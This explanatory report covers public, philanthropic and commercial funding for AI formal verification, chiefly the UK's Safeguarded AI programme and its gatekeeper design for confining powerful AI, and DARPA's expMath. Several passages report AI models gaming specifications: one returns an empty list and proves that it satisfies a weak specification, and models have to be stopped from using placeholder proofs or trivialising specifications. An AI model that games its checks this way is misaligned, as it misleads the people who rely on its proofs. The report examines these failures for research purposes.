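# Public, Philanthropic and Commercial Funding to Accelerate AI Formal Verification

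## What is being funded and what it means to bring it forward

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely written requirement, and having a machine check the proof. The system may be a program, a chip or the controller of a power grid. The software that checks these proofs also checks proofs in pure mathematics. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) traces the method back to Turing in 1950 and notes that engineers apply it to only a tiny fraction of software, because verifying a program takes much more human labour than writing one.

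Governments, donors and investors are now paying to have AI do that labour. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and DARPA, the US military's research agency, both run programmes. Philanthropists support free tools through the AI for Math Fund and the nonprofit that develops Lean, the programming language that most of this work uses. Venture capitalists have funded several theorem-proving startups. A very small program is the easiest way to see what all these funders are buying.

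### A sorting function

*Djinnlang* (2026), a paper on a language whose compiler uses AI to turn requirements into code, calls sorting "the canonical example for any specification language". Given the list 3, 1, 2, a sorting function should return 1, 2, 3. A programmer would normally test it on only a few dozen lists, which doesn't show what it does with all the others.

Verification starts from a specification, the precise statement of what the function must do. For sorting it has two conditions, and *Specifications in Practice*, a chapter of a programming course taught in Lean, gives the same two as *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026), a research paper on a newer algorithm. Write f for the function:

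For every list xs: f(xs) is in increasing order, **and** f(xs) is a permutation of xs.

"Permutation" means the same items, each the same number of times, in any order. The words "for every list" call for a proof because there are infinitely many lists, too many to test. The course proves the claim for insertion sort, which takes the first number off the list, sorts the rest, and inserts the number in front of the first item at least as large. Inserting a number into an ordered list leaves the list in order, and the result contains exactly the old items plus that number. It follows that if the function handles every list of length n correctly, it also handles every list of length n + 1 correctly. Since the empty list is already in order, the function handles every list correctly.

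That proof establishes both conditions on all inputs, but nothing about matters the specification leaves out, such as speed. *Vero* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can build verified software, describes an agent that replaced a fast search through an ordered list with a plain scan from the front because the scan was easier to reason about. Every scored specification still held, since none of them covered speed.

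A program that meets its specification can have worse faults than being slow. Suppose the author of the sorting specification forgets the second condition and writes only "the output is in order". A function that ignores its input and always returns the empty list meets this specification on every input, because an empty list has no two items out of order. The proof takes one line and is valid, even though the function is useless.

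Bursuc and colleagues gave language models the task of sorting a list and removing duplicates. To tie the output to the input, the specification required an item to be in the output exactly when it is in the input *and* occurs once in the output. An empty output always satisfies this condition, because every item occurs in it zero times, which makes both sides of the "exactly when" false. One model returned the empty list and proved that it met the specification.

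### Checking a proof without trusting its author

A proof assistant is software that lets people write definitions, claims and proofs as code and checks the proofs step by step. Lean is both a proof assistant and an ordinary programming language, so one file can contain a program and the proof about it. Leonardo de Moura created it at Microsoft more than a decade ago for human programmers, as Cade Metz recounts in the New York Times, and AI systems now write in it too. Its users have built Mathlib, a library of mathematics formalised in Lean. Mathlib's file on sorting defines what "in order" means and proves insertion sort correct, so anyone who needs the definition or the proof can import it.

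At the centre of a proof assistant is the kernel, a small core that decides whether a proof is valid. Everything else, including an AI, can only propose steps for the kernel to check. An AI's proof can therefore be worth having even if nobody trusts the AI, because the kernel rejects wrong steps and a mistake wastes only some computing time. This works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) compares the difference to recognising a needle versus finding one in a haystack, and points out that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a checker. People can read that code instead of the proof.

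Proofs still require some trust, because the kernel might have a bug and every proof rests on axioms. The set-up also has to prevent cheating. Lean has a keyword, "sorry", that stands in for a missing proof, and Bursuc and colleagues had to reject answers that used it and stop models from rewriting the specification into something trivially true. Once such cheating is prevented, a human still has to judge the specification. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 statement of the ARIA programme she directs, Nora Ammann expects that as proof search scales up "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

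AI can help write those too, through autoformalisation, the translation of ordinary mathematics or requirements into a formal language. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a training loop in which one model translates statements from the literature, a second tries to prove them, and both train on the successes. Translation errors can be hard to notice, however. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test of AI-written specifications, gives the example of a requirement that an array be sorted. A formal version that requires strictly increasing numbers looks right but rejects 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, which is sorted. No kernel can catch this error, because it has no access to what the author meant. *Insertion Sort*, a textbook chapter on verified sorting, advises stating the requirement in two different ways and proving them equivalent, which builds confidence but doesn't prove that either version matches the author's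 intent.

### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", a 2024 paper by seventeen researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes using these methods for AI safety. It argues that testing cannot show that a powerful AI system is safe, because testers may miss a failure, and calls for developers to provide a quantitative guarantee instead.

A sorting function only has to produce the right output. An AI system that runs a power grid has to avoid certain *outcomes*, and nobody can state those in terms of outputs alone. So the proposal has a part that the sorting example lacked:

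- The **world model** is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, with the uncertainty included.
- The **safety specification** sets out mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** supplies a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

The AI's output has to pass the verifier before it is used. For a machine that synthesises DNA, the world model would relate molecular structure to disease, and the specification would rule out sequences useful for making pathogens. In another of the paper's examples, an AI rewrites old, buggy infrastructure code as verified code, so that attackers have fewer vulnerabilities to exploit.

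The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proven safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, this lower bound falls to about 37% over a thousand steps.

The paper acknowledges several difficulties. "Harm" is a vague word, and measurable stand-ins for it tend to stop tracking actual harm once a capable system optimises against them. It may not be possible to make a model of human behaviour both accurate and readable. The paper answers the objection that the world is too complex to model by saying that any safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that its own approach at least writes them down. That is fair, but it does not make an adequate model of a city or an economy any easier to build.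 The paper also says that narrower results, such as verified defences against intrusion, would be worth having even if the ambitious versions fail.

One proposed way to reduce the cost of expert labour is to train an AI prover on mathematics and computer science alone and let it act only through a theorem prover. In principle, it would then know little about the outside world and have little scope for harm. If so, funders could push hard on proof ability without also advancing other AI capabilities. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is the largest public attempt to pursue a version of this proposal.

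### Three capabilities under one name

"Verification capability" can mean finding proofs, writing correct specifications, or having verified systems in use. People often confuse these, but funding can advance one without advancing the others.

Finding proofs is unusually well suited to AI training because the kernel accepts or rejects each attempt, so a model can learn by trial and error. Progress has been fast. Metz reports that OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its technology had taken less than a week to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

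Writing specifications is a separate skill. *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark built from programming-contest problems, includes a task about locating a number in a sorted list. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a working program and proved it correct, but against a specification that required only that the answer have two entries. GPT-5.5 wrote a much stronger specification but failed to complete the proof. One problem is no basis for ranking the models, but scoring this one by accepted proofs would have put Claude ahead despite its weaker specification.

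Somebody then has to run the verified system, because it protects nobody if it stays in a repository while hospitals run the old code. As a precedent, Ammann cites DARPA's earlier HACMS programme, in which verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, withstood sustained attack by professional testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter. She adds that proof effort has historically scaled badly with system size. Even a finished proof does not cover everything, since, as Metz notes, designers cannot anticipate all that goes wrong once people start using an application.

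### What would count as arriving first

Funding brings a capability forward if the capability arrives earlier than it would have without the funding. The difference between the two dates is the funding's counterfactual effect on timing. If a grant pays for a proof-finding tool that appears in January, and a company would have released an equally good one in April, the grant brought the capability forward by three months, however impressive the tool is. ARIA requires its programmes to aim at something unlikely to happen without its intervention. Nobody can observe when the company would have released its tool, so every estimate of that date rests on comparison and argument.

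Bringing a technology forward by a few months matters only if something else is on its way. The background idea is differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones so that protection arrives first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced it in *Existential Risks* (2002) as "differential technological development". He thought it was probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because bans get broken and a single breach could be fatal. But he thought people could influence the rate of development and perhaps the order. His examples were developing vaccines ahead of biological weapons, and defences against destructive nanotechnology ahead of offensive nanotechnology. He also noted that a development that helps attack and defence equally is, with some exceptions, neutral for security.

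In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a principle for research funders and regulators. Their example of societies already practising it is low-emission energy. Their announcement of the preprint credits Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, though the phrase was already in the 2002 paper. The principle requires that someone can foresee what a technology will do and that someone can shift its timing relative to other technologies. They find that both requirements are sometimes met. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), renames the principle but keeps the requirements.

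For verification, the dangerous capability is chiefly autonomous cyberattack: AI that finds and exploits software flaws by itself. The question then takes a form that evidence can bear on. By how many months does a given sum move a given capability, and is that more than the gap to the dangerous one? Suppose that without the funding, usable verification would come G months after the attack capability. The money brings verification forward by *a* months, and brings the attack capability forward by *b* months as a side effect. Verification arrives first only if

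*a* − *b* > G.

If verification would otherwise come twelve months late, and funding brings it forward by five months but adds one month to the gap as a side effect, verification still comes eight months late. The funding has done some good by shortening the period of exposure, but it has not changed the order of arrival. The answer also depends on which capability *a* refers to, because a sum that speeds up proof-finding by a year may speed up deployment by a week.

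Funders of this work believe that tools, libraries and theory are shared goods which companies have little reason to build, so fairly modest sums can bring the date forward. The opposing view is that frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable general models, will produce the same ability anyway, which puts *a* close to zero. Another worry, about *b*, is that a model that reasons better about why code is correct may also reason better about how to break it. And if AI already finds proofs easily, then specifications and adoption limit progress, and money spent on better provers goes where it is least needed.

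## A dedicated public programme: the UK's Safeguarded AI

ARIA launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 to show that a powerful AI system could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees of safety. David Dalrymple, first author of "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", designed it. Nora Ammann worked on it with him from the start and had succeeded him as director by May 2026. The programme has £59m, about 7% of ARIA's five-year budget, which the technology news site TNW (2024) put at £800m. The programme ends in December 2027.

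Less than halfway through the programme, Dalrymple cancelled the part that would have paid for new machine learning, because he expected frontier laboratories to supply many of the same abilities without ARIA's help. In effect, he had concluded that the £18m would make much less difference than he had once expected.

### The directors' case for public money

AI agents now write code much faster than people can check it, and Ammann expects science and engineering to run into the same problem. She argues that society then suffers security breaches that better checking would have prevented, and goes without useful AI systems because nobody can vouch for them.

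Her most detailed argument is about cyberattack. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, she agrees that defenders should use AI to find and patch bugs, but she doesn't think this can settle their contest with attackers. Better bug-finding helps both sides about equally, and defenders also have to work around legacy systems and uptime requirements to deploy each patch, which fixes only one vulnerability.

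A proof can rule out a whole class of vulnerabilities at once. Ammann's May 2026 call for cybersecurity proposals limits this claim to "pure cyber", meaning attacks that work only by sending bits to running code. Such an attack succeeds by driving a program into a state its designers did not intend, so it fails if they can specify every acceptable behaviour and prove that the program stays within that specification. The claim does not cover phishing, misconfiguration, tampering with suppliers or physical side channels (such as leaks through power use).

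ARIA attributes 30–40% of the damage from cyberattacks to "pure cyber" and estimates that a robust solution would be worth £1 trillion a year or more. The £1 trillion figure relies on a European Commission estimate that cybercrime cost £5 trillion in 2020. It also assumes that verified code replaces vulnerable code everywhere, and that criminals who can no longer break the code don't turn to phishing instead. ARIA's £59m funds an attempt to capture a small part of that £1 trillion.

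The case for public funding is that proving software secure benefits everyone who relies on it, whoever paid for the proof, and that the work takes a lot of labour. ARIA describes the benefit as a public good. Verifying the seL4 microkernel's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, a rate of roughly 340 lines per person per year. Ammann thinks AI can reduce that labour, and she wants the tools for doing so to be open source by default.

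### The gatekeeper plan

The 2024 thesis proposed using powerful AI to design much narrower systems that would be checked before release. For a power grid, for example, people, with help from AI, would write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what must not happen to it. A frontier AI system, confined to a secure facility and never connected to the grid, would then design a controller to balance supply and demand, along with evidence that the controller met the specification. A "gatekeeper" would check the evidence and release the controller only if the evidence passed.

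Dalrymple wanted a working demonstration to persuade people that powerful AI should be deployed only in this way. ARIA divided the work into three technical areas: tooling, machine learning and applications.

Tooling covered the languages for writing models and specifications, the software for storing and checking them, and the interfaces for using them. ARIA funded 22 theory projects for the languages and offered £14.2m for the software and interfaces. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA: Safeguarded AI* listing (2025), the £14.2m was expected to support three to six teams for 27 to 30 months, with a decision after the first year on whether to continue.

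The programme's applications area would test the gatekeeper in real industries. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), this area has nine research teams, two of them led from Oxford. Another team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

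For machine learning, ARIA wanted a single new institution. ARIA (2025) set aside £1m to be shared by up to five teams preparing proposals. Its June 2025 call then opened the competition for one £18m award to any team that met its conditions. The winner had to be a UK non-profit with world-class security and commitments of at least £3.6m from other funders. For-profit companies could not apply directly, though an AI company could set up a separate non-profit to do so. Applicants could write up to 40 pages on governance and organisation and up to ten on the research. ARIA wanted the work done where neither model weights nor algorithmic ideas could leak, because it considered the capabilities important, and dangerous if handled carelessly.

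In one of the technical questions, applicants had to forecast how their own work would improve their measures of success over two years, while allowing for general progress in AI. This bears directly on counterfactual effect, because a team that expected general progress to produce most of the improvement would have weakened its case for a grant.

### Why Dalrymple stopped the £18m award

Applications were due on 1 October 2025. Close to that deadline, Dalrymple told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would more likely than not select nobody. The chief technology officer asked why they shouldn't stop at once. Dalrymple hadn't realised this was an option but quickly agreed, and ARIA's chief executive approved it on a call.

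Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November. He said every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, had also exceeded expectations, and he based his view on a trend across four or five models. He now saw much less value in a dedicated machine-learning team because "we now expect many of these capabilities to come online soon by default."

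Dalrymple expected companies to build the abilities "by default", meaning for their own reasons. He did not expect them to build the tools that such models would need, so ARIA moved the £18m to tooling. He also widened the toolkit's purpose beyond controlling physical systems to include verifying software and hardware, and to cover groups of AI agents whose work people need to audit.

Dalrymple's evidence supports the direction of this judgement better than its details. The METR chart that accompanied the interview tracks the length of software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. It doesn't measure whether a model can describe a power grid mathematically or prove anything about a controller. Dalrymple was forecasting a specialised skill from general progress, and he claimed only that "many" of the capabilities would arrive.

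Dalrymple may also have expected to choose no winner because a suitable one was hard to find. Few groups could have founded a secure non-profit, recruited leading researchers and raised £3.6m on that timetable. He gave the falling value of the work as his reason, and nothing contradicts him, but he did not discuss the strength of the applications, so an outsider can't tell how much this difficulty contributed.

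As a second reason, Ammann said in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would work on making society more resilient instead. This removed the political half of the original plan. A gatekeeper can show that one controller is safe for one grid, but it reduces the danger from powerful AI in general only if developers elsewhere accept the same restriction.

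ARIA's programme page gives a related reason for dropping the next round of gatekeeper applications. The plan was based on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not be made openly available, which ARIA now considers false. If anyone can use a dangerous model through an ordinary chat service, offering a safer route to the same model doesn't stop an attacker from using that service. ARIA let its existing application projects run to completion, considered extending a few, and redirected the area towards cybersecurity.

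| Part of the programme | Plan in mid-2025 | Plan from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Languages, software and interfaces for the gatekeeper | A broader open toolkit, with the £18m added |
| Machine learning | £18m for one UK non-profit | Cancelled |
| Applications | Two to four industries, with products or pilots by the end of 2027 | Verified security software first, other fields later |

### What the toolkit is supposed to do

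Today's proof assistants were designed for human authors. Ammann wants large numbers of AI agents to work simultaneously on models and proofs that may be several orders of magnitude larger than any so far.

They first need a common language. A grid combines continuous physics, random demand, ordinary software and perhaps a neural network making the decisions, and engineers model each of these differently. The theory projects are meant to produce a single dissertation-length definition of languages that can express all of them together. A specification could then limit the probability of a blackout relative to what it would have been without the new controller. Ammann likens the most ambitious version to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, the theory behind SQL databases. In August 2026, ARIA listed 15 theory projects as active and seven as closed.

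The storage system would replace text files with structured objects that AI agents can search and change directly. For example, one agent might replace the insertion sort in a large program with a faster method while another writes a proof that depends on sorting. Ordinary version control compares lines of text, so if the two agents edited different lines, it merges their work without reporting a conflict, even if the new sorting function is wrong.

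In ARIA's design, an agent can make a change conditional on a proof. The database would accept a new sorting function, for example, only with a proof that it meets the specification, and a failed merge would identify the broken requirement. The system would check new material without rechecking everything already stored. Every theorem in the database would be true, provided that the checker and its axioms were sound. Soundness matters more as the database grows, because thousands of later proofs could depend on one false theorem accepted through a bug.

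Speed also matters, because an agent may try many steps before one works. Each agent would therefore keep its own copy of the data and synchronise it later, and checking would run in parallel, close to the AI model that proposes the steps.

Some systems are too complicated for a conventional proof. For these Ammann proposes neural certificates, whose classical ancestor is the Lyapunov function. Let x and y be two quantities that should both settle at zero, for instance a grid's deviation from its target frequency and the controller's correction. Suppose that at each step

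x_next = 0.9y and y_next = −0.9x.

Starting from x = 0 and y = 1, x jumps to 0.9, so somebody watching only x might think the system was getting worse. Now define V = x² + y². After one step,

V_next = (0.9y)² + (−0.9x)² = 0.81(x² + y²) = 0.81V.

V is zero only when x and y are both zero, and it falls by 19% at every step from any starting point. Both x and y must therefore shrink towards zero, and neither can exceed the square root of V's starting value. One line of algebra proves this for every starting point and all future time, which no number of simulations could do. A function like V, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and always falling, is a Lyapunov function.

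Nobody could guess a suitable V for a national grid run by a neural network, but a second neural network can learn one. Training adjusts the second network until V falls at every state in a sample. A checker then searches the whole region for states where V fails to fall, and any counterexample it finds goes back into training. ARIA's database would store the finished certificate beside the model it applies to, and would keep the counterexamples from failed attempts for the next search. As with an ordinary proof, a small trusted program determines whether the certificate is valid. That program has to cover every state in the region, and its result holds only for the model of the grid.

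To help people judge specifications, Ammann wants interfaces that show edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. For the sorting specification that does not require a permutation, such an interface could list accepted outputs for the input 3, 1, 2, including the empty list. A reader who would not have spotted the missing condition in the formula could then see that something was wrong. Once a system is running, a monitor would compare events with the mathematical model and report departures from it.

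A separate group of projects deals with who decides what the specification should be. Operators, customers and regulators may disagree about how much risk of a blackout is acceptable, and a proof cannot settle that disagreement. A regulator also needs some assurance that a company's proof applies to the system the company installed.

### The £20m test in cybersecurity

ARIA opened its £20m cybersecurity call on 20 May 2026. It planned to fund three to six "Blue Teams", at about £2.5m to £3.5m each, to build security software with machine-checked proofs. One independent "Red Team", funded with £2m to £3m, would try to break what they built.

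Work proceeds in eight-week sprints. A Blue Team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, the Red Team attacks it for one, and in the last week the Blue Team studies the results and agrees its next target with ARIA. The Red Team can watch the work throughout, so it has some knowledge of the component before its attack begins. The short cycle lets ARIA raise its targets as AI improves. The two-year plan for the machine-learning body would have made this harder.

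One of ARIA's suggested targets is the control plane for WireGuard, a protocol for encrypted connections that many organisations use to build private networks across the internet. The control plane is a separate layer of software that decides which devices may connect to which. A team would have to prove that only authorised devices can discover and reach other machines, and only those that policy allows, and that this stays true whenever somebody enrols a device, changes a key or revokes access. A stolen laptop, for example, should lose its access as soon as its owner reports the theft. Researchers have already verified parts of WireGuard's encryption, but ARIA thinks most of the practical risk is in the control plane, which nobody has verified.

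The proof would assume that the organisation issued its digital identities correctly. If a thief tricked the help desk into registering his laptop, the verified software would follow its specification and let him in. ARIA is paying for a Red Team because specifications can be incomplete and threat models can miss real attacks.

The grant terms show how far the programme has moved from building its own AI. Ammann tells applicants to use whatever AI and tools they can get. ARIA expects teams of two to four people, with computing costs averaging up to £200,000 per sprint, or up to £1.4m over seven sprints, which is roughly half of a typical award. Teams keep ownership of their software but must publish every specification and proof so that outsiders can inspect their claims.

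By mid-October 2026 ARIA's programme page listed eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA puts their total funding at £22m, an average of £2.75m each. Both figures exceed the plan in the call. ARIA had sized the Red Team to work with three to five Blue Teams at once, so eight will stretch it unless ARIA has also enlarged the Red Team.

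More awards may follow. Innovate UK Business Connect advertised a second round with a deadline of 31 October and decisions due on 30 November, though ARIA's *Funding* page still listed the call as open in late November. In early December, ARIA's page for applicants showed no result for that round, but the page was presumably out of date, since it still said the first winners would be announced "in the coming months".

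### A failed plan or a revised one

The programme has failed to meet its 2024 aims in important respects. It won't create the machine-learning institution, it has dropped the next stage of gatekeeper products, and its director no longer counts on the international agreement that those products were meant to encourage. Verified security software is worth having, but it doesn't replace the gatekeeper, which would have restricted what a powerful AI system could do to the world. A verified remote-login server, for example, resists human and AI attackers but doesn't restrict the AI itself. Of the new projects, those on containing AI agents sound closest to the original purpose.

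The cancellation looks like a sound funding decision. A body funded at the end of 2025 would still have had to hire staff and set up secure premises, with two years left to outdo companies that had already exceeded Dalrymple's expectations. Cancelling cost ARIA at most the £1m for preparing proposals, though it also wasted the applicants' effort. The £18m stayed in the programme, and the tooling teams kept their contracts.

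The argument that ended the old plan may also apply to the new one. If AI agents will soon do weeks of software engineering by default, they may also be able to write a database for proofs. ARIA's best reply is that a shared toolkit needs more than the ability to build it. Somebody has to choose a common format, publish it under an open licence and persuade rival groups to adopt it, and a company that trains models has no obvious reason to do that for everybody else. This reply is plausible for standards and maintenance, but less convincing for the code itself, which gets easier to write with every new model.

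### What could be ready by the end of 2027

Under the June 2025 schedule, the theory teams would deliver their language definition in September 2026, and the software teams would finish in August or September 2027. The scope and budget have grown since then. If the old dates still hold, the finished toolkit will arrive about three months before the cybersecurity projects end on 30 November 2027, in time for one full sprint. Blue Teams may be able to use early versions, but they will have to use other tools for most of their work, so they could succeed without showing that ARIA's own toolkit works well.

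Because of the cancellation, the machine-learning body that was due to take over maintenance of the code in 2027 will never exist. Ammann lists the upkeep of the open-source tools among the questions she has yet to answer, along with documentation, standards and governance.

The cybersecurity projects should produce results sooner. At most eight sprints can fit between September 2026 and November 2027, and seven is more likely given ARIA's planned pauses. Over those 15 months, a team of two to four people provides 2.5 to 5 person-years of work. To verify something comparable to seL4 in that time, AI would have to reduce the human labour by a factor of about five to eleven. The sprints should show fairly quickly whether it can, and the Red Team's reports will show whether the specifications were worth proving.

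Getting the components into use will probably take longer. ARIA counts adoption as the programme's ultimate test. It offers to introduce teams to infrastructure operators and may give extra money to those close to deployment. If a team has taken no steps towards deployment or commercialisation within twelve months of finishing, ARIA may reassign the team's commercial rights or require it to release the software openly. For a project that finishes on schedule, the twelve months end in late November 2028.

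## Speeding up mathematics and proof for the state: DARPA

About six months after ARIA cancelled its £18m machine-learning award, DARPA began paying university teams for similar work on AI that finds proofs and writes them in formal languages. Unlike ARIA, DARPA hopes to speed up pure mathematics and treats formal proof as a way of checking the AI's reasoning. An earlier DARPA programme did fund verified software, and paid professional attackers to try to break it.

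### The case for an AI co-author

DARPA set out its plan in *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)*, a call for proposals dated 30 April 2025, and gave two reasons why mathematics advances slowly. First, mathematicians break a hard problem into lemmas, smaller statements that together prove the theorem, and finding good ones takes a lot of exploration. Second, proving the lemmas is slow, and mistakes can cause long delays. The gap in Andrew Wiles's original proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took more than a year to repair.

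A proof assistant would catch such a gap, but someone must first translate the mathematics into a formal language. According to NYU Tandon's *NYU to Participate in Federal Effort to Build AI Collaborator for Mathematics*, an expert needs from a day to several weeks to formalise one page. AI was little help when DARPA planned the programme. HigherGov's *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)*, a republished US procurement record, describes autoformalisation as poor and not yet able to handle graduate textbook problems.

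DARPA hypothesizes that automating abstraction will speed up mathematics by orders of magnitude. Abstraction here means finding lemmas general enough to reuse on other problems. DARPA thought technology companies were neglecting abstraction because they aimed at school olympiad problems and relied on purely statistical methods. If the companies had continued to neglect it, expMath could have had a large counterfactual effect.

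The benefit to defence is indirect, because faster proofs would have to lead to new theorems, and those to new technology, before the military gained anything. The programme's tests cover only the proofs. DARPA lists problems with hard mathematics at their core, including quantum computing, theoretical models of cybersecurity, and factoring the products of two primes, on which much encryption depends. In DARPA's *Math + AI = Tomorrow's breakthroughs* (2025), programme manager Patrick Shafto argues that the United States must change how people do mathematics to keep its technological lead.

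### Hidden lemmas and a hundredfold speed-up

DARPA divided expMath between teams that build AI systems and teams that evaluate them, and no organisation may do both. The builders' systems must break theorems into lemmas and translate ordinary mathematics into a formal language and back. Every six months, the evaluators test the systems on textbooks and research papers. DARPA asked the evaluators to cover at least partial differential equations (with Navier–Stokes as the example), number theory and computational complexity.

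In the suggested test, an evaluator removes a lemma from a text and the AI has to supply it. In the proof about insertion sort, for example, the evaluator would keep the theorem that the output is always in order and delete the lemma that inserting a number into an ordered list keeps the list in order. The AI would have to propose that lemma or an equivalent, write it in Lean, prove it, and explain the proof in ordinary language.

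Such a test is hard to run fairly. Two lemmas can do the same job without being logically equivalent, so somebody has to judge whether a substitute counts. The AI may also have memorized the answer, since one of the textbooks DARPA suggests dates from 1980 and may well be in its training data. DARPA therefore requires the evaluators to include lemmas from outside the training data, which is difficult to guarantee for a commercial model whose training data is secret.

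Builders succeed if their systems predict and prove the missing lemmas in 90% of problems, 100 times faster than a graduate student working by hand. DARPA judges the evaluators on how precise their estimates are relative to the resources they use.

A hundredfold gain on lemmas would not make mathematics a hundred times faster. Suppose finding and proving lemmas takes a share *p* of a mathematician's time, and AI does that part 100 times faster. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

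1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/100).

If *p* is 80%, the factor is about 4.8. Even a tenfold gain requires *p* to be about 91%. Mathematicians spend the remaining time choosing problems and understanding results, and DARPA holds that understanding advances mathematics more than technical correctness does.

The tests also fit awkwardly with the idea of an AI co-author. DARPA's *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that evaluations would focus on fully automated systems. DARPA would use human subjects only to confirm that AI is faster than people, not to study how the two work together. A tool that made mathematicians much more productive but needed frequent guidance could score badly.

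### Who has the money

DARPA selected 13 university-based teams in March 2026, according to UCLA Samueli Newsroom's *UCLA Team Awarded $5 Million DARPA Contract to Develop AI for Math* (2026). Computer scientist Wei Wang leads the UCLA team, which includes Fields Medallist Terence Tao. In UCLA Mathematics' *UCLA Research Team Signs $5M Contract with DARPA for AI Research*, Tao describes the task as decomposing and formalising proofs automatically and at scale, which could give mathematicians new ways to use the existing literature.

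The federal record copied in HigherGov's *HR001126CE054* (2026) lists UCLA's contract at up to $5,046,736 and the number of bids DARPA received as 43. DARPA had told applicants to budget for 36 months from 1 January 2026, but UCLA's three years began on 18 March, with $442,900 initially committed.

| Team | Award | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA | $5.05m | Breaking up and formalising proofs, using Lean and Isabelle (another proof assistant) |
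| Maryland and MIT | $2.6m | Building experts' problem-solving strategies into language models |
| UC Irvine and USC | $2.6m | Measuring how much AI helps mathematicians with unsolved problems |
| NYU, with Oklahoma State | Not announced | Assistants that translate between mathematical papers and Lean |

The Maryland project will employ eight to ten graduate students, as Maryland Today's *UMD to Lead DARPA-Funded Effort to Accelerate Mathematical Discovery With AI* reports. The project's researchers plan to record how experts reason, including the failed attempts that published proofs leave out.

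The UC Irvine and USC study may correct a weakness in the official metric. UC Irvine News' *UC Irvine, USC receive $2.6 million DARPA grant for AI* describes a study of mathematicians working on real research problems. The study measures both AI's accuracy and its effect on discovery. FirstIgnite's *UC Irvine & USC Secure $2.6M DARPA Grant for AI in Math* (2026) lists the same three fields as DARPA's call, so the grant very probably belongs to expMath.

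The programme's total funding is not public. DARPA gave applicants no budget and told them only to match their costs to the work. The three known awards total about $10m. If the other ten teams received between $2.6m and $5m each, the university awards would total roughly $36m to $60m, but this estimate is weak because it is based on only three awards.

### First results, and a premise that has aged

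NYU's team has released a tool that lets mathematicians direct a formalisation as AI agents work on it. *Lea* (Patel, Arturi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a user can edit the proof, change the plan or stop an action. The paper cites a survey in which 81.7% of students and researchers preferred full or partial human control.

Their one case study concerns partitions, the ways of writing a number as a sum of positive whole numbers when order doesn't matter. The number 9, for instance, is 5 + 3 + 1. Draw that as rows of five, three and one dots, lined up on the left. The largest square of dots that fits in the top-left corner is two by two. Remove it, and the leftover dots form a smaller partition to its right (3 + 1) and another below it (1). Mathematicians call this the Durfee square. Every partition has exactly one, so one can count all partitions by sorting them according to its side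 length *s*. If p(n) is the number of partitions of n, this gives

Σ p(n)Xⁿ = Σ X^(s²) / [(1 − X)(1 − X²)…(1 − Xˢ)]²,

where the left-hand sum runs over n and the right-hand sum over *s*, both from zero. The X^(s²) stands for the square, and the squared product counts the two leftover partitions.

A person can follow this argument from the drawing, but Lean can't, and Mathlib had no definition of either the diagram or the square. A mathematician outlined the argument in a few chat messages, and Lea, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, produced a complete proof over three sessions, calling sub-agents 38 times. The mathematician sent 28 messages, mostly to approve definitions or methods Lea had proposed, and made one substantive correction, after a sub-agent proved a trivial restatement of an earlier lemma instead of its target.

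The demonstration is promising, but Patel and colleagues compare Lea with no other tool and acknowledge that its output needs expert revision to meet Mathlib's standards. It also doesn't show that DARPA has advanced the underlying proof ability, which came from OpenAI's model. Four mathematics papers credit the same award. *Symmetric Kahane–Salem–Zygmund Inequalities and the Supremum Norm* (2026) used Lea to check several proofs. *Hardy–Littlewood Constants Beyond Polarization* (2026), *Typical Bohnenblust–Hille Ratios* (2026) and *Rigidity of Exact Contractivity in the Complex Polynomial Bohnenblust–Hille Inequality* (2026) used OpenAI's ChatGPT.

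Others have since been closing the gap that DARPA identified in 2025. *Beyond the Library* (2026) presents Theo, a system that formalised the main theorems of seven research papers, taking results from earlier work as axioms. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an essay on mathematics and AI, says autoformalisation "began to work in earnest" in 2026. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) gives 4 September as the date Anthropic announced its work on formalising Fermat's Last Theorem, which DARPA had used to illustrate how slowly proof advances. In the same month, OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which DARPA had named as an example of the mathematics its evaluators should cover.

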